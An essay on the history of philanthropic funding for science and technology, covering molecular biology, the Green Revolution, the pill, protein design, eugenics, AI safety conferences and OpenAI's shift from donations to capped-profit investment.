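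Few physicists took this seriously. Bryce DeWitt, a young theorist who needed money for a house, entered anyway. In his essay, he told the judges that looking for a gravity shield was a waste of time and that physicists should first try to understand gravity better. He won first prize in 1953.

The essay brought DeWitt to the attention of Agnew Bahnson, a North Carolina industrialist with his own hopes of defeating gravity. Bahnson raised money for an institute at the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill, and DeWitt and his wife, the physicist Cécile DeWitt-Morette, went to run it. In January 1957 they held a conference on gravity there. Public bodies, including the US Air Force and the National Science Foundation, paid for most of it.

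General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, was then a neglected field. Physicists disagreed about whether gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that the theory seemed to predict, carried any energy. At Chapel Hill, Richard Feynman argued that they do by describing two beads that can slide along a stick with a little friction. A passing wave would change the distance between the beads, so they would rub against the stick and warm it. The energy that heated the stick must have come from the wave. This simple argument helped persuade physicists that gravitational waves might be detectable.

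Joseph Weber, an engineer turned physicist, attended the conference and later built the first gravitational wave detectors. Other scientists could not confirm the signals he reported, but in 2015 the American observatory LIGO detected a wave from two colliding black holes. The National Science Foundation had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the observatory.

Babson played a small part in this, because general relativity was reviving anyway. Specialists had met in Bern in 1955, John Wheeler was building a strong group at Princeton, and Weber had already studied with him. In the 1960s astronomers discovered quasars, extremely bright and distant objects whose energy they could hardly explain without strong gravity. The Chapel Hill conference probably sped up the revival by introducing the revival's leaders to one another. Without the essay prize, Bahnson might never have heard of DeWitt.

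Babson never got his gravity shield. Relativity gives no reason to expect one, because it describes gravity as the shape of space and time, and no known material would block that. His foundation survived because it stopped insisting on a shield. Its contest became an ordinary prize for essays on gravitation, and later winners included Stephen Hawking. Babson's odd motive did little harm because the judges were willing to reward an essay that rejected it.

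### Introductions and respectability

DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel around the 2010 Singularity Summit, where Hassabis and Legg were speakers. Hassabis has told interviewers that he went hoping to meet Thiel, who helped to pay for the event. He expected to get only about a minute with Thiel at the party afterwards, and had read that Thiel was a keen chess player. Instead of describing his company, he asked Thiel about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move very differently. Thiel was interested, and invited him and Legg back the next day to make their proposal.

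Such careful planning suggests that the founders would have found money without the Summit. Hassabis and Legg had also already met, at a London neuroscience unit that Hinton set up in 1998 with money from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation. That gift, which paid for research posts rather than a conference, may have mattered more to DeepMind than the Summit did. But few investors in 2010 would have funded a company whose only plan was to build AGI, and a conference about AGI was one of the best places to look for such an investor.

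No evaluation of the Summit could have predicted any of this. Karnofsky, who was already sceptical of the institute, wrote on the GiveWell blog in June 2010 that he intended to go to that year's Summit. The most important business of the weekend took place at a party, and he could have attended every talk without learning about it. DeepMind later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is now a standard tool in biology.

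The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico had a more modest aim, to make AI safety a normal subject for AI researchers. It brought people who worried about superintelligence together with university scientists and staff from AI companies, including DeepMind's founders. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. Elon Musk announced his $10 million gift within days. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and the institute divided about $7 million among 37 of them.

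Musk might well have given the money without the meeting, because he had been publicly warning about AI since the previous summer, after reading Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. But he would have had fewer places to send the money. The letter came with a list of research topics that established computer scientists endorsed, and several of those scientists then applied for grants.

Alignment became respectable more slowly than the signatures suggest. David Krueger has said that most academics regarded it as very fringe until quite recently, a period that includes years after the Puerto Rico conference. Signing a letter that calls for beneficial AI doesn't commit a scientist to anything, and many who signed had no intention of working on the subject. The 37 grants are better evidence of a change, because the people who took them had to spend time on it.

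### Bioethics

The most impressive return on a small sum in this kind of giving came in medical ethics rather than technology. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and that the money probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

Doctors had long been the recognised authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that their training did not answer. Scandals also damaged the public's trust in them. One was the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease developed. Most doctors did not want to spend time on ethical questions, so philosophers and theologians took them up.

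Donors gave these newcomers somewhere to work. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, which ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Some of its early staff wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

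When government commissions and courts began looking for experts, the bioethicists were ready. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one in the first two years. In 1983, only 4.3% of large hospitals surveyed had an ethics committee. Two years later, 60% of hospitals had one, after a presidential commission had encouraged the committees and published a model law.

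Muehlhauser suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he says it is hard to know. He quotes the sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who think it would very likely have been "stillborn" without the combination of private and federal money. The early funders included a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, as well as private donors.

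A comparison with Europe gives a rough test of how much the donors' money mattered. European doctors had the same new machines and dilemmas, but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the authorities largely without bioethicists. The American Medical Association, by contrast, had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience since 1903. The historian Robert Baker argues that this left a gap that somebody was bound to fill. If he is right, similar grants in the Netherlands would have achieved much less, and the American donors owed their success to luck as well as good judgment.

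Bioethics also succeeded because an expert in medical ethics has authority if judges, hospitals and medical schools accept that authority. Meetings, journals and textbooks can bring about this acceptance, but a technology also has to work.

The change was not necessarily good. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments, and some people think this caution harmed patients. A donor who wanted faster medical progress might consider the whole effort harmful.

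### How often do the obvious methods work?

Muehlhauser finds that most of the obvious ways to build up a young academic field have been tried and often work, which is encouraging for donors. These include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

The use of economics to study law is one of his better examples. Henry Manne, a legal scholar with a talent for fundraising, ran economics courses for law professors and federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Manne's fellowships helped 33 economists through law school, and 16 of them found academic jobs. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at leading law schools, starting with the most prestigious so that others would want to keep up. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989.

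His sample cannot show how often donors who try these methods succeed, because he chose cases that resembled research on the risks of AI as it stood in 2016 and that had good written histories. Fields that failed early are unlikely to have such histories. He did include cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which grew very slowly despite using several of the same methods. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but the other cases more quickly, and warns that he is more likely to be wrong about those. Most of the successes he studied are also in law, ethics and politics, where progress depends mostly on persuading influential people. Some also had powerful supporters. He thinks free-market economics, for example, may owe its rise mainly to the businesses and rich people who stood to gain from it.

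Meetings had a smaller role in a comparison limited to technologies. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, examined ten fields and judged that eight had reached the point where they could continue without their founders' special efforts. The other two were molecular manufacturing and Aubrey de Grey's programme for repairing the damage of ageing. The median time from the first deliberate work to that point was 18 years.

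Only two of the eight technologies are dated to an event. One is AI, which they date to the Dartmouth workshop, although they overstate how much the participants agreed on. The other is lab-grown meat. In 2013 its supporters cooked a prototype hamburger in public, with money from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Unlike most conferences, this event had a product to show, and private investment grew substantially in the following years.

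In their account, papers were better than meetings at starting new technologies, provided they contained a result people could use. A conference talk by Feynman drew scientists to quantum computing, but the field stayed small until 1994, when Peter Shor published a method for breaking widely used codes with a quantum computer. The American government announced funding soon afterwards. For genetic circuits, which make living cells follow simple programmed rules, the turning point was two papers in one issue of *Nature* in 2000, each describing a working circuit. Government grants had already helped bring the scientists together.

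Snodin and Kinniment call these summaries speculative and say they are not experts in the fields. They also looked for the moment when a field became secure, which tends to favour a late breakthrough over any early meeting that made it possible. But their account of RNA vaccines is a useful caution for anyone planning a conference. Research stalled in the mid-1990s because the injections caused deadly side effects in animals, and funders concluded that it was a dead end. Two scientists worked on the problem for about ten years and solved it in 2005, and commercial interest followed. A donor in 1998 would have helped more by paying the two scientists' salaries than by holding a meeting about the promise of RNA.

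## When have private foundations paid for technologies that changed the world?

American donors chose the right scientists and paid them for long enough in at least four cases: molecular biology, high-yield wheat and rice, the contraceptive pill, and the design of new proteins by computer. This is hard to do because donors have to choose scientists before anybody knows what they will find. In each case the donors funded only part of the work, building on others' earlier discoveries and relying on governments or companies to bring the results to large numbers of people.

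### Molecular biology

Molecular biologists explain living things by the structure and behaviour of molecules such as proteins and DNA. The Rockefeller Foundation, which the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller set up in 1913, was their most important early funder. In 1932 it appointed Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, to run its natural sciences division. According to Rees (1987), in *Warren Weaver*, the division had roughly $2 million a year, which was then a large share of the money available for research in the United States. Weaver estimated his biology programme's total funding at about $90 million between 1932 and his retirement in 1959.

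He wanted biologists to use the instruments of physics and chemistry. The ultracentrifuge, for example, spins a solution so fast that its large molecules sink, and measuring how fast they sink helps researchers work out their weight. In X-ray crystallography, researchers pass X-rays through a crystal and use the pattern of scattered rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. Chemists also began to use isotopes, unusually heavy or radioactive versions of common atoms, to label a molecule and follow it through the body.

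According to the historian Robert Kohler in *The Management of Science*, the typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, usually to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 such projects. One grant helped Theodor Svedberg in Sweden develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. At first only a few laboratories had each instrument, so scientists had to travel to learn how to use it (Rheinberger, *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, 2012). The foundation's fellowships paid for young Europeans to spend a year in a leading laboratory.

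The programme could easily have ended early. The Depression had cut the foundation's income, and in 1934 one trustee wanted to spend much of what remained on studying crime. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, thought it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, expected important results only after a few decades of slow work. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review, kept the programme going and soon became the foundation's president.

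Edsall was about right. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 at a Cambridge unit of Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council. Government and industry had begun to fund the field on a much larger scale by the 1950s, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Scientists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, and human insulin made by bacteria, the first medicine produced with that technique, went on sale in 1982. The foundation had paid for methods and for training people, and others used that work to develop products.

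### Did Weaver pick winners or make them?

Weaver's admirers often cite a count of Nobel Prizes that appears to be too high. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, called him the best scientific philanthropist of all time in May 2026. It claimed that molecular biology had won 18 Nobel Prizes by 1965, 15 of which went to people with Rockefeller funding. *A report on scientific branch creation*, a forum post, gives the same figures for 1954 to 1965. The Nobel committees awarded only 24 prizes in chemistry and medicine in those years, and about half were for other subjects.

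Rees writes that in the original count, the geneticist George Beadle identified 18 laureates who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology, 15 of whom had received help from the foundation. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, puts the number at 17. Beadle was himself a laureate and a grantee, and Weaver reported his count, so both men had an interest in the figure. It is probably roughly right, though, because the foundation did support many of the field's leading scientists.

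On average, the help came more than 19 years before the prize, so Weaver was not just funding people who were already famous. He did fund some, including Svedberg and the physicist Niels Bohr, who had both won Nobel Prizes before Weaver arrived.

The statistic is hard to interpret without knowing what share of similar scientists the foundation supported. Suppose it had at some time helped 70% of the able researchers in these subjects. Then about 13 of the 18 laureates would have received its money even if Weaver had chosen recipients by lottery. Nobody has established the real share, but it could well have been high, since few other funders had nearly as much to spend.

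The physicist Max Delbrück, who won a Nobel Prize in 1969, too late for Beadle's list, wrote to Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without the foundation's support, which began in 1937. Delbrück was grateful to his patron, and Kohler has better evidence that Weaver changed what scientists did. Weaver gave few of his biochemistry grants to conventional biochemists, and hardly any to the older leaders of the subject in America, because he preferred physicists, organic chemists and other outsiders. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and many of them had come through his programme.

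In 1936 Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research without significantly changing its nature or quality.

FreakTakes advises today's donors to copy Weaver by concentrating on an extremely young field, as it says he did with about 80% of his budget. Kohler's account supports the claim that Weaver concentrated his funding, but not that he chose a very young field. Many biologists already wanted to apply physics and chemistry to their subject when Weaver took up the idea. He favoured biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology because they had a record of success, good laboratories and a supply of recruits. He left biophysics, a young field with hardly any secure jobs, to more patient funders.

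Historians also disagree about how much the foundation contributed to the field as a whole. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) describes the historian Pnina Abir-Am's 1982 critique of the foundation's role. She accepted that Rockefeller money had moved techniques from physics into biology. But molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, after the war had brought governments into science, and she called the foundation's contribution to its becoming one more apparent than real. Four other historians each wrote a reply.

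The answer matters less for technology than for the history of universities. Making insulin requires the techniques, whether or not a department of molecular biology exists. Weaver seems to have picked many scientists who would have done well anyway, and to have changed what some of them worked on.

### The Green Revolution

The Rockefeller Foundation also contributed to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops through Latin America and Asia in the 1960s and 1970s. It started its farm research programme in Mexico in 1943, ten years after its biology programme, and Weaver later urged it to move further into agriculture. FreakTakes credits him with a key part in the Green Revolution and presents it as his next bet after molecular biology, but he deserves credit more for expanding the farm research than for starting it.

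The American plant scientist Norman Borlaug joined the Mexican programme in 1944. His first task was to breed wheat that could resist stem rust, a fungus that ruined harvests. Breeders normally grew one generation a year, but Borlaug grew two, one in the highlands near Mexico City in summer and one in the north-western state of Sonora in winter, which halved the time he needed. He kept only the plants that did well in both places. These turned out not to depend on a particular length of day, so farmers could grow them in many parts of the world.

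Fertiliser then made the ears so heavy that the tall stalks fell over. The solution came from Norin 10, a short Japanese wheat that an American government scientist had brought home after the Second World War. Orville Vogel, a government breeder in Washington State, crossed it with American wheat and sent seed to Borlaug in the early 1950s. Borlaug combined the short stalks with the rust resistance of his own wheat and released the first of the new varieties in 1962. The foundation's best-known success thus depended on public research in Japan and the United States.

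Mexican wheat yields rose from about 0.75 tonnes a hectare in the mid-1940s to about 3 tonnes by 1970, helped by more irrigation and fertiliser. India's wheat harvest grew from 12.3 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Yields rose by about a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 tonnes a hectare, and farmers sowed roughly a quarter more land with wheat. The 1965 harvest was a good one, before two years of drought, so measuring from that year doesn't exaggerate the growth.

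Rockefeller and the Ford Foundation repeated the method with rice. In 1960 they founded the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. Ford gave about $7 million for buildings and equipment, and Rockefeller supplied senior scientists and paid much of the running costs. The institute's breeders crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a short one from Taiwan and released the result as IR8 in 1966. IR8 could yield nearly 10 tonnes a hectare in ideal conditions, but ordinary farmers got much less. Even so, the average yield in the Philippines rose from about 1.2 tonnes a hectare in the early 1960s to 2.2 tonnes around 1980, a very large gain for a country's main food.

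Governments did most to spread these crops. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966, guaranteed farmers a price for their wheat and subsidised fertiliser. From 1971, a group of governments, foundations and international agencies took over much of the research centres' funding. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that people in developing countries would have had 13 to 14% fewer calories by 2000 without the modern varieties. Their estimate covers national breeding programmes as well as those the foundations began, so the donors deserve credit for only part of the benefit.

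The geographer Carl Sauer warned the Rockefeller Foundation in 1941 that American plant breeders could ruin Mexico's native crops by pushing commercial ones. Farmers did abandon many local varieties. The new wheat also suited the large irrigated farms of Sonora much better than the small plots where most poor Mexicans grew maize. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers have pumped out groundwater faster than rain replaces it. In Indonesia, insecticides killed the spiders and other animals that ate the brown planthopper, a rice pest, and the planthopper then destroyed large areas of the new rice in the 1970s.

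Defenders reply that lower yields would have meant more hunger or more forest cleared for farmland. They can also say that much of the damage came from cheap electricity for pumps and subsidised chemicals, which were political choices. This is only a partial defence, because the breeders designed the plants to respond to fertiliser and water. The benefits look much larger than the harms, but the people who benefited were not the people who were harmed.

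The Rockefeller Foundation returned to rice between 1984 and 2000 with a biotechnology programme involving over 700 scientists. The programme produced a map of the plant's DNA by 1988 and helped make rice the standard plant for studying cereal genes. The Rockefeller Archive Center also says that "golden rice", genetically engineered to supply vitamin A, offered better nutrition to millions, but very few people have eaten it. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court halted cultivation in 2024.

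### The contraceptive pill

The contraceptive pill depended more on a single donor than any of these crops did. Gregory Pincus, a specialist in reproduction, worked at the Worcester Foundation for Experimental Biology, a small research charity he had co-founded in Massachusetts. In 1951 the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger persuaded him to look for a contraceptive that women could swallow. Planned Parenthood gave him a few thousand dollars, and the drug company Searle declined to fund him.

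Sanger then introduced Pincus to Katharine McCormick, a biology graduate of MIT who had inherited a fortune from her husband's family, makers of farm machinery. She gave him $40,000 in 1953 and had given about $2 million in all by her death in 1967. Public money was unavailable. Massachusetts law made it a crime to give anyone contraceptives, and in December 1959 President Eisenhower said that birth control was not the government's business. Most drug companies feared a Catholic boycott.

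Biologists had known since the 1930s that the hormone progesterone stops rabbits from ovulating, as it does naturally during pregnancy. Pincus's colleague Min Chueh Chang confirmed this and then tested about 200 related compounds. Natural progesterone works poorly by mouth, but chemists at Searle and at the Mexican company Syntex had recently made synthetic versions that work well. Searle's version turned out to contain traces of oestrogen, another hormone. When the chemists removed it, women bled between periods, so the researchers put it back. McCormick's money paid for the animal tests and much of the human research, and she constantly pressed Pincus to go faster.

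The ethics of those trials were poor even for the time. The gynaecologist John Rock gave the hormones to his infertility patients, hoping their fertility would rebound afterwards. Pincus also tested the hormones on psychiatric patients at Worcester State Hospital, who were in no position to refuse. The first large trial began in 1956 in Puerto Rico, where contraception was legal and many poor women badly wanted it. The women in the trial knew the pill prevented pregnancy, but nobody told them it was experimental.

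Edris Rice-Wray, the doctor in charge, reported that the pill worked very well but that 17% of the women had side effects such as nausea and dizziness, which she thought was too many for general use. Pincus and Rock attributed many of these complaints to suggestion. Three women died during the trials, and nobody did autopsies to find out whether the pill was responsible. The researchers could have known better, because the Nuremberg Code had set out the principle of voluntary consent in 1947.

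American regulators approved Searle's pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and about 6.5 million American women were taking it five years later. Doctors soon found that it could cause dangerous blood clots. Manufacturers cut the hormone doses, which are now a small fraction of the original. A larger and more careful trial might have revealed the risk earlier.

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz later found that young American women with legal access to the pill married later and entered professions such as law and medicine in greater numbers. McCormick's money was probably not the only possible route to this result. Syntex already had a suitable hormone, and the German company Schering sold its own pill in 1961. But these companies could follow a trial that someone else had taken the risk of funding. Without her, the pill would probably have arrived several years later.

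### Proteins designed by computer

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. David Baker of the University of Washington, one of the Foresight Institute's early prizewinners, starts with a shape that doesn't exist in nature. He and his colleagues use a computer to search for a chain that should fold into it, then put the matching gene into bacteria and check whether the protein the bacteria make has the intended shape. They first made an entirely new kind of protein structure this way in 2003.

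David Baker's Institute for Protein Design opened in 2012. Open Philanthropy gave it about $11 million, partly for work on a universal flu vaccine. In 2019 a group of donors gave it $45 million over five years through the Audacious Project, which raises money for ambitious charities. Such grants let the institute hire engineers and pursue projects that didn't fit an ordinary government grant.

One result was a Covid-19 vaccine. The institute's scientists designed two proteins that assemble themselves into a hollow ball. They attached 60 copies of the part of the virus that binds to human cells, because the immune system responds more strongly to a surface covered in repeated shapes. The South Korean company SK bioscience developed the vaccine. In a trial with about 4,000 adults, the vaccine produced roughly three times as many neutralising antibodies as AstraZeneca's. South Korea approved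 it in June 2022. By then most people had received other vaccines, and the company stopped making it that November for lack of demand.

Most of the money for this vaccine was public. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which gets most of its funding from governments, committed more than $200 million to its development, over three times the two gifts combined. Federal grants had also supported Baker's research since the 1990s. Donors helped to build an excellent institute, and scientists around the world now use its methods to design enzymes and possible drugs. But of the four successes, this one has the weakest claim so far to have changed ordinary people's lives.

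### The Eugenics Record Office

Patient and ambitious donors have also supported a bad cause, eugenics. The biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910 to study human heredity and to improve the population by controlling who had children. Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, gave it land and roughly half a million dollars. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research charity that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie had endowed, ran it from 1918 until the end of 1939.

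The office did very well by the measures it used, and would also have done very well by modern measures of policy impact. It trained more than 250 fieldworkers, who filled hundreds of thousands of index cards with the traits of American families, and it published bulletins and a newsletter. Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, wrote a model law for the compulsory sterilisation of people he considered unfit. Virginia based a law on it in 1924, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1927. Laughlin also advised the congressional committee that drew up severe limits on immigration.

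The science was worthless. Fieldworkers with a few weeks of training used interviews and gossip to decide whether people, including dead grandparents, were "feeble-minded" or "shiftless". Davenport then treated each label as a simple inherited trait, like the colour of a pea. He also proposed that naval officers inherited a love of the sea. Families share poverty, schooling and habits as well as genes, and his method could not separate the effects of these. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan publicly criticised this kind of reasoning in the 1920s.

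American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century, many of them under laws like Laughlin's. Nazi Germany's 1933 sterilisation law also resembled his model. In 1935, after donors had supported the office for 25 years, a committee of outside scientists told the Carnegie Institution that the office's records were useless for studying human genetics.

Weaver's programme included some such ideas too. He asked his trustees in 1934 whether genetics might let people "breed, in the future, superior men". *Biopower*, a chapter on the rise of molecular biology, argues that he wanted to use the life sciences for social control. Fortunately, his grants mostly paid for measurements and experiments, and a donor's aims don't change an ultracentrifuge reading. The index cards at Cold Spring Harbor were less reliable because they included the prejudices of the people who wrote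 them.

### Comparing the cases

The five cases differ in how much was already known, how easily the donor could recognise success, how long the money lasted, and who could spread the results.

| Case | Existing scientific base | Clear test of success | Patient money | Partner able to scale up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Strong in physics, chemistry and genetics | For single experiments, but not for the whole programme | Yes, from 1932 to the 1950s | Governments, later drug companies |
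| Green Revolution | Strong: plant breeding and known dwarf varieties | Yes: yield and resistance to disease | Yes, from 1943 | Governments and farmers |
| The pill | Strong: hormone research and new synthetic drugs | Yes for preventing pregnancy, poor for rare harms | Yes, from 1953 to 1967 | Searle |
| Protein design | Strong: decades of mostly public research | Yes: the protein's shape and function | Yes, with grants of about five years | SK bioscience and a vaccine coalition |
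| Eugenics Record Office | Very weak for human behaviour | No | Yes, from 1910 to 1939 | State legislatures and Congress |

Long-term funding and a powerful partner made the Eugenics Record Office more dangerous. It had neither a sound scientific basis nor a test by which its donors could have discovered they were wrong. The comparison suggests that donors should look for both before committing to decades of funding.

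A clear test of whether a technology works can miss its other effects. Pincus could see within a month whether a woman had ovulated, but a trial with a few hundred women was very unlikely to reveal a blood clot that affects one user in several thousand. Borlaug could weigh his harvest, but he could not predict from its weight what would happen to groundwater in Punjab twenty years later.

Even a tiny sum can be valuable if a partner is ready to scale up the work. In 1941 Weaver arranged to pay for Howard Florey of Oxford to travel to the United States to look for companies that could grow enough mould to make penicillin for tests on patients. The American and British governments then invested heavily in mass production (Conn and Laney, *Science Philanthropy Stories*, 2025). Paying Florey's fare would have achieved little without both that investment and his earlier experiments.

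The organisations that promised assemblers and revival from the dead also had some patient donors. But they had no technique that already partly worked, so there was nothing for a company or government to scale up. These cases fit the pattern in the table but support it only weakly, because we knew how every case had turned out before we chose the columns.

### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

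Survivorship bias is the error of studying only successes and treating them as typical. Four successes could come from 20 serious attempts by donors to create a technology, a success rate of 20%, or from 2,000, a rate of 0.2%. The histories of the four would look the same either way, and more examples of success would not help, because the number of attempts would still be unknown.

The same error affects advice about how to give. Suppose 90% of successful programmes had a patient donor. Having a patient donor would help predict success if only 30% of failed programmes had one, but not if 90% did. The percentage for failed programmes is usually missing, because few people write their histories.

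Much writing about philanthropy doesn't try to find out how likely grants are to succeed. Conn and Laney chose their stories to "inspire and motivate" donors. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Medical Philanthropy Sprouts 61 Nobel Prizes* starts from the winners and looks back for Rockefeller money, as Beadle did. There is nothing dishonest about this, but such stories can only show a donor what is possible.

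Weaver's record looks more ordinary when the failures are included. His division paid for research on "mitogenetic rays". The Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch believed that dividing cells gave off this faint radiation and that it made neighbouring cells divide. Other laboratories could not confirm the effect, and most scientists stopped believing in it. In 1936 Weaver named the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch among those whose work best showed his programme's deeper influence, but her theory that proteins are closed cages of linked rings soon proved wrong.

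He also helped to start the field of machine translation, with much less success. His 1949 memorandum proposing that computers could translate languages stimulated research in several countries. The Rockefeller Foundation supported some of it, and the American government paid for much more. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged that machine translation had little prospect of being useful soon, and most of the government money went elsewhere. Computers now translate well, using methods developed decades later.

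Calculating a success rate requires a complete list of grants, made before anyone knew the results. Weaver's 39 projects from 1934 would be a reasonable place to begin. A historian could find out whether each one produced a method that others used, and what became of similar scientists whom the foundation turned down. The rate would still apply only to one unusually rich foundation in the 1930s, when it had few rivals and much unexplored science to choose from.

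## Can a charity build a technology that costs billions?

Donors paid for the contraceptive pill and high-yield wheat while the work was fairly cheap, and companies and governments took over when it became expensive. OpenAI's founders wanted a charity to stay in charge from the first experiments to an AI that might transform the economy. OpenAI reached the front of its field, but within four years of its launch it was relying on investors.

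### The $1 billion pledge

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its donors had committed $1 billion. The donors included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud computing business, and OpenAI's own Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. According to emails OpenAI published in 2024, Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the others did not give.

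OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, or 13% of the announced sum. This was not exactly a broken promise, because the pledge had no deadline and the founders had said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. But it is hard for an organisation to sign a long contract for computers when it doesn't know whether donors will send the money.

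Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years from March 2017. Together they supplied about half of the total.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the largest AI safety grant of its day. It wanted influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and research, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

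### What OpenAI achieved on gifts

OpenAI's early research was useful and mostly cheap. In 2016 it released Gym, a free collection of simple games and control problems on which researchers could compare learning programs. In 2017 it published a training algorithm that many other laboratories adopted, and it worked with DeepMind on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Its software beat a leading professional in a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2.

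The most important result was the first GPT model, in June 2018. Researchers trained a neural network to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. Nobody had to label the text, because the right answer was always the next word in the book. The researchers then trained the network briefly on particular tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. It beat the best previous results on nine of the 12 tests they tried.

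Training took a month on eight graphics chips (GPUs), or 5,760 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $17,000, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Transformer points out that a university laboratory could have afforded it.

Several other groups were close to the same idea. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that GPT used, in 2017. In February 2018 a team at the Allen Institute for AI, a charity in Seattle, and the University of Washington released ELMo, which also learned from unlabelled text before it was applied to a specific task. Google's BERT came out four months after GPT and outperformed it on most tests. Without OpenAI, the method would probably still have arrived in 2018.

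OpenAI was more unusual in how much it scaled up the idea afterwards. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 13 times as many as the first GPT model. It was the last major language model OpenAI announced before opening itself to investors.

### Why gifts were not enough

Computing was the main problem. OpenAI's researchers calculated in 2018 that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. To keep up with that trend for three years, an organisation that spent $1 million on its largest training run would need about 1,500 times as much computing. Even if the price of computing halved every year, one run would then cost about $190 million, more than OpenAI received in gifts over five years. Growth later slowed to perhaps four- or fivefold a year,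 which is still much faster than any charity's income grows.

OpenAI was also competing with companies for staff. It paid its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget. DeepMind, which Google owned, spent about $442 million in total that year.

In its court filing, OpenAI argued that by 2017 it needed more capital than donations could raise. It had a legal interest in saying so, because Musk was suing it for turning to investors. But Musk had taken the same view. In December 2018 he emailed OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year. Hardly any donor could have given that much. The Gates Foundation spent about $5 billion on all its causes that year.

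OpenAI's founders disagreed more about who should be in charge. Early in 2018 Musk proposed to take control, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk left the board that February, and OpenAI lost the donor who had promised to cover any shortfall.

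### A company with capped profits

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for those in the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Employees could also share in the profits, which made it easier to compete with Google's salaries. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

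Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. It then built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, about 1,250 times as many as the first GPT model used. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines and published the results in 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and could do many tasks from a few written examples, without the extra training for each task that the 2018 model needed. Microsoft got an exclusive licence to the underlying code a few months later.

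Microsoft added a reported $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Much of this money came back to Microsoft as payment for computing, so the deal also brought it a large customer.

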